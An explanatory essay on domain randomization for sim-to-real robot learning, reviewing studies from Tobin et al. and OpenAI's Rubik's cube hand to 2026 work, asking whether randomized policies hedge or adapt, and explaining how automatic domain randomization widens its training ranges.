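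In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Tobin, Fong and colleagues trained a network to locate an object on a table precisely from a single webcam image. For each training image, the simulator randomized the lights and the textures of all surfaces, and added up to ten irrelevant objects. It also moved the camera within a box of 10 by 5 by 10 cm, turned it by up to 0.1 radians and changed its field of view by up to 5 per cent. The target's colour was random too, so the network could recognize it only by shape and size. Tobin and colleagues kept the table height fixed because they were estimating positions from one image taken by an uncalibrated camera.

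The error averaged about 1.5 cm on real images, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation. A Fetch robot that used the estimates to plan its grasps picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts.

Removing parts of the randomization had very different effects. Accuracy fell sharply with fewer than about 1,000 textures. Without irrelevant objects in training, the error on cluttered real tables rose from 1.8 to 7.2 cm. Without camera randomization, the error for an object alone on the table rose only from 1.3 to 2.0 cm. But the real camera stayed in one place, so this tested only how well the network coped with one small misalignment.

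*Robust Visual Sim-to-Real Transfer for Robotic Manipulation* (2023) used the same kind of task, locating a cube in real images. Performance depended a lot on the range of object colours and hardly at all on the range of lighting. A network trained only on randomized simulation did better than one trained on a limited set of real images.

### The eyes of the Rubik's cube hand

The clearest before-and-after comparison comes from the vision network that Akkaya and colleagues trained for OpenAI's Rubik's cube hand. The network estimated the cube's position, orientation and face angles for the control policy.

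| Training images | Orientation error, simulated | Orientation error, real | Position error, simulated | Position error, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not randomized | 3.95° | 128.83° | 2.97 mm | 69.40 mm |
| Randomized | 6.52° | 7.81° | 2.63 mm | 6.47 mm |

Two orientations picked at random differ by an average of π/2 + 2/π radians, or about 126.5°. So on real images, the network trained without randomization judged orientation no better than a random guess, even though it was the more accurate of the two networks in simulation.

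The network can't have achieved this by adapting over time, because its input is three images taken at the same moment and it has no memory of earlier ones. Akkaya and colleagues tried a recurrent vision network but found it very hard to train well enough. The lack of memory also caused a problem unrelated to randomization. The centre sticker of an ordinary Rubik's cube looks the same after a quarter turn, so images from a single moment can't show how far a face has turned in total. For the version that relied on vision alone, the researchers cut a corner out of each centre sticker to make the angle visible in those images.

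Widening the randomization ranges automatically during training raised the orientation error in simulation to 15.76° but slightly lowered the error on real images, to 7.48°. By then the network was more accurate on real photographs than on typical training images.

### When one image is not enough

The landmark calculation works as long as the picture shows how the camera is positioned relative to the robot. Sadeghi, Toshev and colleagues (2017), in *Sim2Real View Invariant Visual Servoing by Recurrent Control*, studied a case where the picture may not show this. A robot arm had to reach an object using images from a camera at an arbitrary viewpoint. The same command could move the arm in opposite directions in the image, depending on where the camera was. This is the same problem as the point mass with the unknown sign, except that here the camera's position determines the sign.

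The controller built by Sadeghi and colleagues used an LSTM that received its previous action along with each new image, so it could make a few movements, detect which way the arm went, and correct its course. They trained it to imitate ideal movements in simulation and to predict future reward. They then adjusted the visual layers with a small number of real images and left the recurrent part unchanged.

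They call the result "view invariant" in the sense that the arm is meant to reach its target from any viewpoint. But the mechanism they describe is in-context adaptation, since the controller has to discover the effect of its actions during the episode. Tobin and colleagues didn't need this adaptation because their camera never moved far enough to swap left and right.

### Appearance against geometry in 2026

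Vision-language-action models are large networks that turn a camera image and a written instruction into robot movements. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, trained one with about 7 billion parameters in its language component to do five two-armed tasks, such as clicking a bell and stacking bowls. It learned by imitating 100 simulated demonstrations per task, with no real data. At each decision, it received the current image from one fixed-lens camera and the robot's joint positions, and predicted a short sequence of movements. It had no record of earlier images.

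Jin and colleagues randomized five factors, first one at a time and then together. Three concern appearance: background textures, lighting and irrelevant objects on the table. The other two are spatial, a camera shift of up to 1 cm and a change in table height of up to 3 cm either way. They then ran the policies on a real robot with changed backgrounds, lights, objects and clutter. Averaged over the five tasks, the real success rates were:

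| Randomized in training | Redrawn once per episode | Redrawn every frame |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.2% | – |
| Irrelevant objects | 8.4% | – |
| Lighting | 12.9% | 13.7% |
| Background | 15.4% | 21.0% |
| Camera position | 20.8% | 26.7% |
| Table height | 26.6% | – |
| All five | 37.8% | – |

The spatial factors helped most. In the bell task, with a plain white background and the same kind of bell as in training, the policy trained without randomization succeeded once in 20 attempts. Randomizing the background raised this to 6, and randomizing the table height raised it to 14. Jin and colleagues suggest that spatial variation strengthens the link between what the policy sees and how it moves. A simpler possibility is that the real table and camera were slightly out of line with the simulated ones, which could make the gripper come down in the wrong place whatever the background looked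 like.

The ranking also depends on how widely each factor is varied, because there is no common scale for comparing 3 cm of table height with a library of 11,000 textures. The policy may still hedge over height. Its training penalizes the absolute difference between the predicted and demonstrated movements, so when the image leaves the height unclear, the best prediction is the median of the demonstrated movements.

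Success rates also depend on more than perception. A variant of the model reached 33.4 per cent on the real robot after reinforcement learning in a simulator without randomization, not far below the 37.8 per cent from imitation with all five factors. Adding randomization during reinforcement learning raised the variant's success rate to 42.8 per cent.

### Every frame or every episode

The right-hand column of the table gives evidence on whether policies hedge or adapt. When the simulator redraws the camera offset at every frame, an estimate from one frame is useless at the next, as with sensor noise. The policy can only tolerate the variation or estimate the offset anew from each image. If visual randomization helped because policies adapted over the episode, redrawing at every frame should remove the benefit. Instead, success rose by an average of about six percentage points for background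 and for camera position, and by less than one for lighting.

This shows that randomization can help even when the policy has nothing to learn about over the episode. It can't show that a policy with memory would ignore a camera offset it could learn about, because this policy had no memory, so redrawing every frame removed no information it could have used.

Redrawing the background at every step gave the policy many more different pictures. With 100 demonstrations, drawing once per episode yields 100 backgrounds. Episodes last between 85 and 313 steps on average, depending on the task, so drawing at every step yields between 8,500 and 31,300. Tobin and colleagues had already found that fewer than about 1,000 textures were too few. If each demonstration has its own background, a network can also learn to recognize the demonstration by that background and repeat the movements that went with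 it, much as a policy can memorize a small number of training simulations. Redrawing at every step prevents this. Jin and colleagues likewise attribute the gain to less overfitting to static scenes. They add that the policy attends more to the relevant objects, but they report only success rates and did not measure attention. A comparison with equal numbers of distinct backgrounds would help separate these explanations.

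The detailed results allow a rough test of invariance. A policy that ignored appearance would succeed equally often whatever the scene looked like. With all five factors randomized, the policies succeeded in 51 per cent of attempts in the plain scene, 45 per cent under changed lighting, 38 per cent with new backgrounds and 25 per cent with irrelevant objects on the table. The objects may have got in the way physically, but a new background such as a tablecloth doesn't, so the lower success rate with new backgrounds shows that the invariance was incomplete.

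When Jin and colleagues kept all five kinds of randomization but switched to a renderer without ray tracing, the average real-world success rate fell from about 38 to 15 per cent. Variety did not make up for poor realism in this newer model, whereas Sadeghi and Levine had found that varied images worked better than realistic ones.

A policy can act the same way in every scene and still represent the scenes differently. *Robust Visual Domain Randomization for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) compared the internal activity of two agents trained on dark and light backgrounds. The agent trained with ordinary randomization had clearly separate representations for the two backgrounds, even when the rest of the scene was identical. The other agent, trained with an extra term that penalized such differences, represented them alike. The return depends on actions, so reinforcement learning alone does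 not directly push a network to discard information about the background.

In *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019) found that, under some training conditions, agents controlling simulated robot arms coped with randomized visuals but failed on the simulator's plain default ones. Agents that had learned to ignore appearance would have handled the default visuals easily. Randomization also made the agents rely more on their recurrent layers, which provide memory. This could mean they were working out what kind of scene they were in, but memory also lets an agent keep track of a target while the arm blocks the camera's view, so relying on it more is only weak evidence of adaptation.

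## What changes when a policy is given memory?

A more direct way to look for adaptation is to train policies with and without memory on the same randomized environments and compare their returns. A memoryless policy usually can't infer a hidden parameter, so it has to hedge. If the policy with memory gets a higher return, it may be using that memory to adapt.

Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization*, give a very small example of what memory can add. The next state is a·x plus the control input u, and the hidden multiplier a is either 1.1 or −1.1, so without control the state grows in both cases. A memoryless linear controller u = kx changes the multiplier to a + k, which has to lie between −1 and 1. That requires a k between −2.1 and −0.1 in the first case and between 0.1 and 2.1 in the second, so no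 single gain works for both. But a controller that uses only the previous state does:

$$u_t=-0.21\,x_{t-1}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad x_{t+1}=a\,x_t-0.21\,x_{t-1}$$

After a few steps, each state is about 0.85 times the previous one if a is 1.1, and about −0.85 times if a is −1.1. The input is then about −0.25x in the first case and +0.25x in the second, and both gains lie in the required ranges. The controller therefore gives opposite inputs for the same current state depending on what came before it, even though it never estimates a.

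*What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) proves that if two histories clearly call for different choices and a policy treats them alike, the policy must make errors after at least one of them.

### What else memory does

Memory also helps in ways unrelated to identifying the environment. Two successive positions give a velocity, and *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* says a policy can also infer contact from changing observations. Averaging over several readings reduces sensor noise. If the robot responds with a delay, a policy that remembers its last few commands can account for those that have not yet taken effect.

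A recurrent network may also be larger than the memoryless one, or harder to train. How a network processes the history matters too. *MLM* (2025) compares two designs for a four-legged robot with an arm. One is a single network that maps past sensor readings directly to actions, and the other has a separate component that estimates the robot's state from those readings. The single network learned more slowly and ended with a lower reward.

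A memoryless policy may also do badly because partial observability disrupts its training, even if a good memoryless policy exists. *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (2026) studies this in a simple control problem, where adding memory had no effect beyond what the algorithm's lookahead parameter had already produced.

A useful control is to repeat the comparison without randomization. If memory makes no difference without it, velocity estimation and ease of training are unlikely to explain a gain that appears with randomization. But the control rules out noise and delay as explanations only if the unrandomized simulator also has both.

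### Pushing a puck

Peng and colleagues trained a seven-joint Fetch arm to push a puck to a random target on a table. The policy lost one point at every step until the puck was close to the target. Because this sparse reward gives little guidance, they reused failed episodes by treating the puck's final position as the target.

Their simulator randomized 95 parameters. The mass of each arm segment ranged from 0.25 to 4 times its default, joint damping from 0.2 to 20 times its default, and the puck's friction coefficient from 0.1 to 5. These values stayed fixed throughout each episode of about four seconds, while sensor noise and the time between actions changed at every step.

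The policy had an LSTM branch, which received the current state and the previous action, and a feedforward branch, which received the state and the target. Peng and colleagues intended the LSTM branch to infer the dynamics. During training, a second network, the critic, predicted the return, which helped show which actions were worth repeating. The critic received the true dynamics parameters, which made its feedback more informative, but the policy could use only what it inferred about them from past states and actions.

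They compared this policy with three feedforward networks. One of these also received the last eight states and actions.

| Policy | Success in randomized simulation | Success on the robot | Robot trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, randomized training | 91% | 89% | 28 |
| Feedforward with eight-step history, randomized training | 87% | 70% | 20 |
| Memoryless, randomized training | 83% | 67% | 12 |
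| Memoryless, no randomization | 51% | 0% | 10 |

Even without memory, randomization raised success on the robot from 0 to 67 per cent. Ordinary feedback and a good compromise were therefore enough for most of the improvement.

Recurrence raised the success rate by 8 percentage points in simulation and 22 on the robot. On the robot, the recurrent policy succeeded in 25 of 28 trials and the non-recurrent policy in 8 of 12. If the two policies were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large in favour of the recurrent one about one time in ten.

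Velocity estimation is unlikely to explain the gain, because all the policies received the velocities of the joints and the puck. Noise and delay are harder to rule out. The eight-step window covers about a third of a second, which should help with both, and the network that used it came close to the recurrent policy in simulation. But on the robot, that network did hardly better than the memoryless one. The recurrent policy may have needed its longer memory to estimate properties such as friction, or its architecture may have generalized better.

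Peng and colleagues also retrained the recurrent policy with some of the parameters fixed. Success on the robot fell to 64 per cent with fixed segment masses, 48 per cent with fixed puck friction, 29 per cent with a fixed time between actions and 25 per cent without sensor noise. The two largest drops came from removing variation that occurs at every step. A policy could still learn something about the delays, because their average was constant within an episode, but it couldn't predict the next noise value from earlier ones. Much of the benefit of randomization in this task therefore came from learning to tolerate variation.

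In a final test, the researchers stuck a packet of chips to the bottom of the puck, which reduced its friction with the table. The recurrent policy succeeded in 91 per cent of trials, about as often as before. The researchers describe this as adaptation, but a hedging policy could also be unaffected. They did not report the same test for the memoryless policy.

### Turning a block

Andrychowicz and colleagues compared memoryless and LSTM policies for OpenAI's block-turning hand, with and without randomization. Without it, both reached the same performance in the same amount of time. With all the randomizations, the LSTM policy did better in simulation. On the real hand, it managed a median of 13 consecutive rotations, compared with 3 for a memoryless policy.

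They also tested whether memory had helped only by improving training. They gave an LSTM to the value network, which is needed only during training and plays the same role as Peng and colleagues' critic, and left the policy without memory. The median rose only to 3.5, so the policy itself needed memory.

Memoryless policies often got stuck on the real hand until time ran out, perhaps because they kept repeating the same failed action.

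This is better evidence for adaptation than the puck results, but the simulator without randomization also left out sensor noise, action delays and other disturbances, so the LSTM may have helped partly by handling those. The robot results are also uncertain. Each policy had ten trials, the LSTM policy's scores ranged from 1 to 50, and the researchers tested the three policies at different times on a hand that often broke and needed repairs.

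They tested the randomizations themselves more carefully, interleaving the trials of five LSTM policies in case the hand changed along the way. The median was 13 rotations with everything randomized and 8.5 without sensor noise. It fell to 2 without either randomized physics or effects such as delays, slack in the motors and random forces, and to 0 with no randomization. Memory helped little on the real hand unless the policy had trained in varied simulations.

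A policy needed about 3 years of simulated experience to learn the task without randomization, and about 100 years to perform equally well with all the randomizations.

Andrychowicz and colleagues also tested whether the LSTM's internal state contains information about the block's size, one of the randomized parameters. Using the state after five seconds of simulated contact, they correctly predicted whether the block was larger or smaller than average in 80 per cent of cases, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. The state therefore does contain this information. But the distance between the fingertips also indicates the block's size, and the researchers do not report how well the current observation alone would have predicted it. The result also does not show that the policy uses this information to choose its actions, a question that OpenAI's later tests on the Rubik's cube hand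 address more directly.

### Walking on two legs

In *Learning Memory-Based Control for Human-Scale Bipedal Locomotion*, Siekmann, Valluri and colleagues (2020) trained policies for Cassie, a two-legged robot. They compared LSTM and memoryless networks of about the same size, with and without randomized dynamics, and trained ten of each kind from different random starting points. The simulator varied 61 parameters, including joint masses, joint damping and the pelvis's centre of mass. Neither the policy nor the critic received the parameter values.

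The measure is how long each policy kept the robot walking, up to a maximum of 40 seconds. The simulation figures are averages over ten randomly chosen sets of dynamics.

| Policy | Simulation | Real robot | Policies that reached 40 s on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, randomized | 40.0 s | 40.0 s | 10 of 10 |
| LSTM, not randomized | 23.5 s | 11.7 s | 2 of 10 |
| Memoryless, randomized | 22.1 s | not tested | – |
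| Memoryless, not randomized | 14.8 s | 12.3 s | 1 of 10 |

In simulation, memory added 8.7 seconds without randomized training and 17.9 seconds with it. The 17.9-second gain would probably be larger without the 40-second limit. One would expect a larger gain under randomization if the LSTM policies had learned to adapt.

But some of the gain has another source, because the LSTM policies also earned much more reward than the memoryless ones in the fixed simulator, where there was no variation to adapt to. This advantage disappeared on the real robot, and Siekmann and colleagues conclude that the LSTM policies had overfitted to details of the simulator's physics. Randomization stopped them from relying on those details.

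The robot results lack the most important comparison, memoryless policies trained with randomization, because those policies moved so shakily that testing them would probably have damaged Cassie. Siekmann and colleagues suspect that the wide randomization kept them from learning well. If so, we can infer little from these policies' shakiness about how well the best memoryless compromise would have walked.

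They then trained a probe, a separate network that predicts a parameter from the LSTM's internal state. The probe's average error in predicting the front-to-back position of the pelvis's centre of mass was 31 per cent for policies trained with randomization and 62 per cent for those trained without it. Randomized training made no difference to how well the probe could predict most other parameters.

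Siekmann and colleagues suggest that joint mass and damping didn't matter enough for the policy to estimate them, so it hedged by learning one way of walking that tolerated the variation. They think the 31 cm range in the centre of mass was too wide for a single way of walking, so the policy adapted to it.

The probe could also make approximate predictions from policies trained without randomization, which did not need to learn these parameters. A recurrent state summarizes recent movements, which depend on the robot's physics, so it will contain some information about the physics whether or not the policy uses it. The 80 per cent figure for the block may likewise reflect information that the policy doesn't use.

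### A robot that needed neither

Xie, Da and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, got different results with Laikago, a four-legged robot. They trained memoryless policies without randomizing the dynamics, and these worked on the real robot straight away. While trotting, the robot could carry an extra 10 kg, about as much as in simulation, and tolerate a delay of 16 milliseconds. Its actual delay was usually below 4 milliseconds.

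A policy can be this robust without identifying anything, partly because errors in a robot's model act much like unexpected pushes. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (Cha, Cha and colleagues, 2026) shows that changing the simulator's parameters is equivalent to adding a joint torque that depends on the robot's state. A policy that corrects the robot's balance from moment to moment can counter much of that torque without identifying its source.

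In Xie and colleagues' experiments, the design of the controller mattered more than randomization. Their policy received an estimate of the body's velocity and controlled joints with low stiffness, which corrected position errors gently. Policies without the velocity estimate, or with stiffer joints, failed on the robot even when they were trained with randomized dynamics.

The policy had no memory of its own, but its velocity estimate came from a Kalman filter, which acts as memory by combining successive sensor readings. Without the filter, the pacing robot often fell sideways. A recurrent policy might have estimated velocity from past readings, and it would then have outperformed the memoryless one without adapting to any hidden parameter.

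Randomization did help with delay. Policies trained without it failed once the delay exceeded 17 milliseconds, while a policy trained with random delays of up to 20 milliseconds could handle 32. Xie and colleagues recommend randomizing only the parameters that the simulator gets badly wrong, though they warn that other robots and faster movements may need more randomization. Simulator error could also explain the contrast with Cassie, whose real centre of mass probably differed a lot from the simulated one.

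### When the recurrent network fails to learn

*Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) tests two standard learning algorithms, A2C and PPO, on six simulated tasks, such as balancing a pole and making a two-legged "half-cheetah" run. It compares each algorithm alone with versions that add either EPOpt, which trains on the environments where the policy does worst, or RL², which is meant to produce adaptation. RL² gives a recurrent policy two episodes in the same environment and lets it keep its memory between them, so it can use what it learned in the first episode during the second.

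The table gives average success rates when both training and testing used the same randomized range.

| Method | Memoryless network | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|
| A2C | 77% | 72% |
| PPO | 71% | 41% |
| EPOpt with A2C | 8% | 21% |
| EPOpt with PPO | 85% | 15% |
| RL² with A2C | – | 46% |
| RL² with PPO | – | 30% |

Packer and colleagues conclude that plain training generally works better than the specialized methods. The main exception is EPOpt with PPO and a memoryless network, which had the highest success rate within the training range. Outside that range, plain A2C did best, with a success rate of 64 per cent against 59 per cent for EPOpt with PPO.

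These results are weak evidence against adaptation, because the recurrent networks often failed to learn the tasks. Even when training and testing used a single fixed environment, PPO succeeded 78 per cent of the time with a memoryless network and 27 per cent with a recurrent one. There was nothing to adapt to, so the difference must come from training. When RL² did learn a task, it could do very well. With A2C on the pendulum task, it succeeded in almost 100 per cent of episodes within the training range and about 82 per cent outside it.

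The benefit of memory also varies in more recent work. In *VIRAL* (2025), which trains a humanoid to walk and handle objects using camera images, policies with a history consistently did better than one that saw a single step, and longer histories helped further. *MuGen* (2026), which tests humanoid controllers in 1,024 randomized simulations, reports that too much history lowers performance. Fujinami and colleagues gradually lengthen their controller's memory during training to find a first controller that stabilizes all the sampled systems. They prove that training from this first controller finds the best controller of its kind, provided that the first is close enough to the best and the systems are similar enough.

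Memory can also make a policy overconfident. If a parameter stays fixed throughout each training episode, a policy can estimate it more and more precisely as the episode goes on. *Robust Control under Stationary Ambiguity* (2026) points out that the policy then learns to act with growing confidence, which is a mistake if the real system changes partway through. A robot hand using a light grip on a dry block, for example, may be slow to adjust if the block becomes wet.

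### What wide ranges cost a memoryless policy

Many researchers say that wide randomization makes policies conservative, but few measure the effect. Xie and colleagues measured it for trotting. Their memoryless policy reached 1.1 metres per second when trained without randomized dynamics and 0.9 when trained with them, a loss of 18 per cent in both simulation and reality. Randomization brought little benefit, since the policy trained without it already worked.

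The most detailed measurements come from drone racing. *One Net to Rule Them All* (Ferede, Blaha and colleagues, 2025) trained memoryless networks to fly two quadcopters, with 3-inch and 5-inch propellers, through seven gates on a figure-eight track. The researchers measured each drone's parameters, then varied them by 0, 10, 20 or 30 per cent during training. They also trained one general policy on ranges wide enough to cover both drones. They tested every policy in a simulator set to the measured values, then flew it on the real drone.

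| Range in training | 3-inch, simulated reward | 3-inch, simulated crashes | 3-inch, real reward | 5-inch, simulated reward | 5-inch, simulated crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 78.6 | 0.6% | 8.1 | 99.4 | 2.0% |
| 10% | 77.6 | 0.3% | 59.7 | 92.8 | 1.5% |
| 20% | 69.0 | 0.0% | 55.6 | 88.3 | 0.3% |
| 30% | 60.0 | 0.0% | 53.6 | 74.0 | 0.1% |
| General | 64.7 | 5.4% | 49.3 | 76.8 | 1.2% |

In simulation, a randomization range of 10 per cent lowered the reward by between 1 and 7 per cent, and a range of 30 per cent lowered it by about a quarter. On the real 3-inch drone, the policy trained without randomization soon missed a gate, and the policy trained with 10 per cent did best. Going from 10 to 30 per cent lowered the real drone's reward by about a tenth and its average speed from 7.1 to 6.4 metres per second.

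A wider range makes a task harder to learn, and all the policies had the same amount of training, so poor learning could explain part of the loss. But the policies trained with 20 and 30 per cent randomization crashed less often than those trained with 0 per cent, and poor learning would probably have made them crash more. They flew more slowly and crashed less, as one would expect if they were hedging.

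The general policy fits this pattern less well. It crashed more often than any of the specialized 3-inch policies, so caution alone doesn't explain its lower reward. It also scored higher in simulation than the policies trained with 30 per cent ranges, even though most of its ranges were wider. One possible reason is that its ranges kept the four motors fairly similar, whereas the percentage ranges varied each motor's parameters separately. Unequal motors probably make a drone harder to fly than equally weak ones do.

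Randomization doesn't always make a robot slower. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) reports that a policy trained without randomization was slightly slower than one trained with it, even when tested in a simulation without randomization. When the policy trained without randomization was run on the real robot, the robot vibrated strongly and fell over immediately.

If the general drone policy loses reward because it has to hedge, memory should help it. Ferede and colleagues tried adding up to three past actions or states to its input, some of them spaced a tenth of a second apart. They also tried giving it the true parameters, which makes it an oracle policy. Neither gave a clear improvement.

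The specialized policies show that knowing the parameters is useful for this task. The general policy scored 76.8 on the simulated 5-inch drone, and the policy trained only for that drone scored 99.4. A network that receives the parameters could in principle fly each drone as well as its specialist does, so either training failed to find such a policy or the network was too small to represent it. Ferede and colleagues call the result unexpected and suggest longer training or a different way of presenting the parameters. When even the oracle policy shows no gain, the lack of a gain from memory doesn't show whether adaptation would help.

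## How did automatic domain randomization train the Rubik's cube hand, and how well did it work?

OpenAI spent months adjusting the randomization ranges by hand for its 2018 block-turning policy, because ranges can be too narrow or too wide. For the later Rubik's cube hand, Akkaya and colleagues developed automatic domain randomization (ADR), which widens each range when the policy performs well at the edges of that range.

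### How the ranges widen

Training starts in one simulated environment, calibrated to the physical robot. ADR controls each environment parameter through a setting λ, which a formula converts into a physical value. The cube's sliding friction, for example, is its default value times e^λ, so λ = 0 gives the default. Each setting ranges from a low end l to a high end h, and both ends start at the calibrated value.

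In about half of the episodes, the simulator draws every setting uniformly from its range, independently of the others. In the other half, it tests the edges:

1. Pick one setting and one end of its range at random. Fix the setting there and draw all the others as usual.
2. Run an episode and record the number of successes. A success is one goal reached, such as a target orientation of the block, and an episode ends after 50.
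3. After 240 episodes at the same edge, average the results.
4. If the average is at least 20, move that end outwards by 0.02. If it is 10 or less, move it inwards by 0.02. Otherwise leave it alone. Then clear the record and start again.

Here is an example with invented numbers. The friction setting ranges from −0.50 to 0.50. At 0.50 the policy averages 23 successes, so the high end moves to 0.52, which raises the highest friction from 1.65 to 1.68 times the default. At −0.50 the policy averages only 8, so the low end rises to −0.48. The range is as wide as before but has shifted towards higher friction.

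Progress is slow because moving one end of one range from 0 to 1 takes 50 steps, which requires at least 12,000 episodes at that end.

Akkaya and colleagues summarize the width of all d ranges by their entropy, in nats per dimension:

$$\mathcal H=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\log(h_i-l_i)$$

Two invented ranges of widths 1.00 and 0.80 have an entropy of (0 − 0.223)/2, or about −0.112. Widening the first range to 1.02 raises the entropy to about −0.102. A negative value means only that the geometric mean of the widths is less than 1. Entropy depends on the scale of each setting, so it is a rough guide to how difficult the environments are.

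ADR can vary only what the simulator models. To cover other effects, Akkaya and colleagues added a neural network with random weights that disturbed the hand's movements and pushed on the cube. ADR also set the strength of these disturbances. In simulation, random networks worked better than opponents trained to defeat the policy, which Akkaya and colleagues attributed to the random networks' greater diversity. The simulator drew a new network for each episode and kept it fixed throughout, so a policy with memory could in principle learn its pattern.

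### Why variety might lead to adaptation

Akkaya and colleagues hypothesize that a policy with memory, trained on the most varied environments possible, will learn how to learn. They argue that the network has limited capacity, so if there are too many environments to memorize a special solution for each, it has to learn a general procedure for improving in whichever one it is in.

This argument leaves out hedging. Limited capacity does not rule out hedging, because a single compromise strategy probably needs less capacity than a learning procedure. A policy that had memorized solutions would also still need to adapt, because it would have to identify which one to use.

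ADR may discourage hedging in another way, although this is an inference from the algorithm, not an experimental result. As a parameter's range widens, a single compromise strategy works less well at both ends. A policy that can only hedge should therefore drop below 20 successes at the edges sooner than one that adapts, and its ranges should stop widening sooner.

How much sooner depends on what counts as a success. The policy had 32 seconds to reach each block orientation, and the better policies needed about 5 seconds on the real hand. Turning the block slowly and securely would still count as a success, so ADR puts little pressure on a hedging policy until its compromise makes it drop the block or get stuck.

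### The hand and its training

A standard program, Kociemba's solver, chose the sequence of moves to solve the cube, and the policy only carried them out, one at a time. Each goal was either to turn the top face by 90 degrees or to flip the whole cube so that another face was on top. Akkaya and colleagues had found that turning the top face was far easier than turning the others.

The policy was an LSTM network that sent commands to 20 joints 12.5 times a second. A separate vision model supplied the cube's position and orientation, and a motion capture system tracked the fingertips. In most experiments, sensors inside a modified cube measured how far each face had turned.

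Training took several months on 64 graphics processors and 29,440 CPU cores. It used about 13,000 years of simulated experience, compared with about 100 years for the 2018 hand. During training, Akkaya and colleagues changed the network, the simulator, the ADR algorithm and the training settings. Starting again after every change would have wasted months, so they trained each new network to imitate the old one and continued from there.

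A more accurate simulator still helped. On a simplified cube with two movable parts, a policy trained in the original simulation averaged 4.8 rotations on the robot. After the researchers recalibrated the simulated hand and improved the model of its finger joints, a newly trained policy averaged 14.3.

### Results with the block

Akkaya and colleagues first tested ADR on the 2018 task of turning a block. Each policy had 500 trials in simulation and 10 on the robot.

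| Training | Time | Entropy | Mean successes, simulated | Mean successes, robot | Median, robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual randomization | 13.78 days | −0.348 | 42.5 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| ADR (small) | 0.64 days | −0.881 | 21.0 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| ADR (medium) | 4.37 days | −0.135 | 34.4 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| ADR (large) | 13.76 days | 0.126 | 40.5 | 13.3 | 11.5 |
| ADR (XL) | months | 0.305 | 45.0 | 16.0 | 12.5 |
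| ADR (XXL) | months | 0.393 | 46.7 | 32.0 | 42.0 |

The manual randomization and ADR (large) policies are directly comparable because they had the same network, computing power and training time. They scored about equally in simulation, even though the test used the manual policy's training ranges. On the robot, five of the ADR policy's ten trials beat the manual policy's best score of 11.

The manual policy was at a disadvantage, though, because OpenAI had chosen its ranges for the 2018 hand and had since modified the hardware. When Akkaya and colleagues reran the original 2018 policy, its average fell from 18.8 to 4.0. They did not retune the manual ranges for the new set-up, so the comparison shows that ADR can do without retuning, but not that it beats ranges carefully tuned for the current robot.

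The entropy for manual randomization, −0.348, roughly measures how much variation the finished policy could handle, not the width of its training ranges. Akkaya and colleagues obtained it by freezing the policy and letting ADR adjust the ranges until they stopped changing. The ranges of ADR (large) were about 1.6 times as wide as these on average. Applying the same procedure to a memoryless policy would show how far hedging alone can go, but all the policies in these robot tests had memory.

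Policies trained on wide randomization ranges still worked quickly on the robot. ADR (large) averaged 4.5 seconds per success and ADR (XXL) averaged 5.2. The manual policy averaged 32 seconds, which probably includes long periods when the hand was stuck.

### Results with the cube

In each cube trial, Akkaya and colleagues started with a solved cube and had the hand scramble it, always with the same sequence. This takes the same kinds of moves as solving a scrambled cube but is easier to set up. The full scramble consisted of 43 goals (26 face rotations and 17 flips). A trial ended when the hand dropped the cube, spent 128 seconds on one goal or reached 50 successes.

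| Training | Face angles from | Mean successes | Half scramble | Full scramble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual randomization, two weeks | Sensors | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| ADR, two weeks | Sensors | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| ADR (XL), months | Sensors | 17.8 | 30% | 10% |
| ADR (XXL), months | Sensors | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
| ADR (XXL), months | Cameras | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

These percentages are imprecise because each row has only ten trials. The best policy completed the full scramble twice, and in another trial it stopped one goal short. Two successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate between about 3 and 56 per cent.

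Individual moves were more reliable than the low success rates for full scrambles suggest. Over its ten trials, the best policy reached 268 goals and failed at eight, a success rate of about 97 per cent per goal. At that rate, the chance of completing a full scramble, which takes 43 goals in a row, is about 28 per cent. When the cameras had to estimate the face angles as well, the rate per goal fell to about 93 per cent, which lowers the chance to about 4 per cent.

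Akkaya and colleagues also put a rubber glove on the hand, tied fingers together, covered the hand with a blanket and poked the cube with a toy giraffe. The policy still managed several rotations and flips in each case, but they did not measure success rates. These tests also don't distinguish hedging from adapting, because a policy that used the same firm grip in every situation could handle a glove as well as one that adjusted its grip.

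### The argument over "solving"

OpenAI announced the work in October 2019 as "Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI claims, called the announcement misleading. According to Design News, his main objection was that the hand relied on an algorithm it was given and had not learned to solve the cube. He also pointed out in The Gradient that the cube was custom-built. The Next Web reported that Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist at the time, complained of "bad faith criticism".

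OpenAI had disclosed the main facts. In its announcement, it named Kociemba's algorithm as the source of the solution steps, and Akkaya and colleagues wrote that they were not studying how to find those steps. Near the top of the announcement, OpenAI also gave the success rates as 60 per cent in general and 20 per cent for a maximally difficult scramble. But the 60 per cent is for the half scramble, which has 15 face rotations. The fair scramble that Akkaya and colleagues drew at random for their tests had 26, and the hand completed it only 20 per cent of the time. Marcus's criticism of the headline was therefore still reasonable.

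The solver matters less for judging the robotics. Irpan (2019), who called the work a neat result in dexterous manipulation, notes that in OpenAI's timeline the simulated hand solved the cube after two months. Getting the real hand to turn a solid block took another year, and getting it to solve the cube took 14 months more.

OpenAI also claimed in its launch posts, which Boykis reproduces, that the system "quickly adapts to reality". Liang and Kurenkov note in *OpenAI's dexterous robotic hand* that OpenAI emphasized the policy's robustness to disturbances absent from training.

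### Curriculum, ranges and training time

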